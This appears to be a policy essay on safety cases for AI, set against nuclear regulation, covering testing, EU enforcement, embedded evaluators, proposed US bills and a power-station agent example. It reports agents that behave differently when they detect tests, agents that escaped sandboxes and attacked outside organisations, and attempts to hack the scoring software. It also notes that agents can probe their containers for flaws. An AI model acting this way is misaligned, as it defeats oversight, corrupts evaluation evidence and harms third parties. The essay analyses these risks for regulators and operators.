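A licensee can specify the welds, X-ray machines and types of defect that its AI system has to handle, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every task, so it cannot define a complete operating envelope to test. The developer can instead list outcomes to prevent, such as help with a biological weapon. That makes a safety case possible, but the case covers only the listed harms and would not help much with other errors, such as giving a technician the wrong valve number.

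Safety evidence also goes out of date when a model is updated. Retraining resets the count of successful trials, as it does for a weld reader, and frontier developers release new models far more often than power stations replace safety equipment. A new tool can create a hazard even if the model hasn't changed, such as when an agent that could only read email gains the ability to send it.

Tests may also give a false picture if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose an agent takes a harmful shortcut in one real task in 1,000, but recognizes nine out of ten tests and never takes the shortcut in those. It would have about a 74% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure, compared with 5% if it could not recognize any of them. An analyst who applied the usual formula to the clean record would wrongly conclude that the failure rate was below one in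 1,000. More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the sample does not represent real use.

Nuclear designers often put a physical barrier, such as a strong glovebox wall, around an AI component so that they don't have to rely on it. The corresponding barriers for a software agent are limits on its permissions and network connections, which are mostly software too. Unlike a robotic arm in a glovebox, a capable agent can search its surroundings for flaws such as a weak password or a programming error, so the strength of its container depends partly on the agent's abilities.

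Finally, harm may spread beyond the trial. The FCA capped the number of customers in a test, and the CAA can close a block of airspace, but an AI agent that reaches the internet can affect organisations that never agreed to take part and may not know a test is under way.

### Agents that left their test environments

In computing, a "sandbox" is an isolated environment for running software that might be unsafe, and it does not involve a regulator. In the summer of 2026, two such sandboxes failed to contain the agents inside them.

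OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), an analysis of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, says that the OpenAI agents also tried to hack the software scoring them.

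These incidents are strong evidence against assuming that a test environment will contain an agent, because both companies have specialist security staff and strong reasons to avoid such a disclosure. The incidents do not show how often containment fails, because nobody has published the number of comparable tests that ended without a breach. But a safety case that relies on containment now has to treat escape as a credible fault and include a way to detect it, stop the agent and warn the people affected. Attempts to interfere with the scoring may also deprive the developer of evidence about how the agent performed.

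They also weaken the idea that testing is a safe first stage of deployment, because the harm came before either company had decided to release anything.

The European Commission's AI Office, which gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, has asked both companies for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on Euronews reporting, says the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient. The Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Bloomberg reported in December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission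 said only that it was assessing the replies.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers both incidents, which may give the companies a defence. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape in this way.

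One possible reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents entered real organisations. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate exercise to gather data, which does not describe an accident well. A second reply, which seems stronger, is that Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from a model's development. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A court would still have to decide how that duty fits with the exemption, and whether breaches of a few organisations amount to a systemic risk.

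Nuclear law avoids this dispute. In Britain, a licensee must control an experiment on existing plant from the time it is first proposed, because radioactive material is just as dangerous in research. Under the AI Act's sandboxes, an authority would also have had a test plan to review and the power to suspend the work, neither of which is required for a company's internal test.

### Putting evaluators inside the laboratory

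Several current proposals would give outsiders a view of this internal work. In September 2026, Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that work on risk could keep up. It also supported embedding evaluators because, although Anthropic's published reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

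There is a good argument for embedding evaluators at AI developers, because an evaluator who works in the building can ask for unreported results and talk to the engineers who ran the tests. The FAA's representatives at Boeing had similar access, but they were Boeing employees, whereas an embedded evaluator works for an outside organization. The NRC has long stationed its own inspectors at American power reactors and moves them after at most seven years to guard against regulatory capture.

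In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legally requiring embedded evaluators and risk assessments, and giving the government power to block risky training. A stronger version, the draft SAFE AI Act in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, including incidents like those of the summer.

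Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the SAFE draft the strongest of three serious bills. Its main weakness, in their view, is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The other two bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, rely on independent verification organisations instead of government testers. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

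Congresswoman Sara Jacobs made the sponsors' case that "[n]o industry gets to police itself" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office. A coalition letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) also argues that voluntary access reaches only as far as companies allow, and calls for mandatory evaluation by independent bodies.

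An evaluator's independence depends partly on who pays it. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rule would prevent laboratories from paying for favorable results, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract next year still has a reason to please the laboratory. Government evaluators do not need such contracts, although the hope of a job at the company may influence them.

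The same Anthropic draft reverses the burden of proof that a nuclear licensee faces. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. An evaluator's finding that the developer had no convincing evidence of safety would not be enough to stop the release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft puts the company's business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

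Whichever body evaluates the models needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require a federal agency to evaluate each model but let the developer release it if the agency missed a deadline. If five laboratories each released six models a year and each evaluation took one team eight weeks, a team could complete six evaluations a year. Three teams would then cover 18 of the 30 models, and developers could release the other 12 without a finished evaluation. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run service might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

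These arrangements resemble a live-trial sandbox because outsiders watch a real system and learn from it. But the SAFE draft would be a form of permissioning, in which the evaluators' findings could lead directly to a refusal. Companies might therefore share less than they would in an advisory workshop, so the law would have to give evaluators a right of access.

### Would this entrench the largest firms?

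Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has been accused of regulatory capture for supporting regulation. The economic argument behind the accusation is that a safety case has a large fixed cost. If evaluation costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $500 million. Large firms also gain from hosting evaluators, because their staff learn what evaluators look for and can help shape the standards that later entrants must meet.

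Legislators can reduce this effect by exempting smaller developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which a new official could raise, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). However, an exemption based on revenue could cover a small company that trains a dangerous model with borrowed money. A threshold based on what the model can do would follow the hazard more closely, but somebody would have to test each model to determine whether it was exempt.

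Some rules would slow the leading companies more than their rivals. In his second essay, Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, and companies with weaker models would not have to wait. The objection that regulation favours the leaders is more convincing when applied to fixed paperwork and privately negotiated standards. Governments could address much of this concern by publishing the tests, charging small firms less and giving all developers the same access to evaluators.

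### A weld reader and a general-purpose agent on one site

Unlike the developer, a nuclear operator can choose the AI's task. Suppose a power station already has an AI weld reader and now wants a general-purpose agent to plan maintenance, a use the second RegLab group examined. The agent would read manuals and past records, then draft instructions for dismantling a pump, including which valves technicians must close first.

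If the agent leaves a valve off the list, technicians could open a pipe that is still under pressure. The operator can handle this error in much the same way as a missed weld defect. An engineer checks the list against the plant drawings, and the technicians confirm that the pressure has gone before they open anything, so the safety case can assume that the agent's draft is wrong.

But if the agent produces 200 sets of instructions a week and an engineer needs half an hour to review each one, the station needs 100 hours of review a week. A manager who wants the promised savings will be tempted to let the reviews get shorter.

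The weld reader can only give a wrong answer about an image. An agent with access to the station's computers might also alter a record, or use a stored password to enter another system. The operator can prevent most of this by giving the agent copies of the records and withholding passwords and any connection to the plant's controls. The worst it could then do is write bad instructions. These limits would also make it less useful, because it could not order parts or update the schedule.

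The operator can build these protections without knowing how the model works, but it also needs information that only the developer has.

| Part of the safety case | Weld reader | Agent: what the developer can supply | Agent: what the operator has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Operator specifies the defects, welds and films | Known limits and unsuitable uses | The task, the permitted actions and the harm a wrong instruction could do |
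| Performance at the start | Tests on unseen images from the site | General test results, including any attempts to evade controls | Trials on the site's own records and equipment |
| Performance in the future | Frozen model, with regular checks | Notice of every change, and continued access to the old version | Repeat tests, and a way to refuse an update |
| Protection against failure | Radiographer and a second barrier | Monitoring of the model, and a way to shut it off | Restricted access, engineers' checks and physical safeguards |

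A developer could write a component safety case for the operator to combine with its own. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, using a fictional company that wants a frontier agent to write software for its robots, which work beside people. They considered the risk that the agent might be scheming, and used Google DeepMind's published work as the component case. They concluded that customers would benefit from such cases, but that frontier developers do not currently make them available.

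Their example also raises timing problems. The company may respond too slowly to a problem it has detected, the agent may become more capable while the safety case is still in force, and faulty code may already be in robots that customers have bought. Switching off the agent would not remove that code. A power station would similarly have to find every instruction a faulty agent had drafted, including those technicians had already followed.

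A single power station is a small customer for a frontier developer, so it has little leverage to demand documents. Several licensees together could do better by inviting a developer to an advisory sandbox and agreeing what a component case should contain. Alternatively, an operator could download a model and run it on its own isolated computers. The operator could then lock the version, as the first pilot recommended, but would have to do its own monitoring and might have no supplier to help if something went wrong.

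Even with a good component case, the operator relies on claims it cannot check. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers list what they do not understand and state whether the decision depends on it. A station manager may not need to know how the agent interprets a manual if an engineer checks every valve. But the manager does need to understand why the agent cannot reach the control system, or have good reason to trust someone who does. Barrett and colleagues devised ways to test such understanding but had not yet tried them on real decision-makers.
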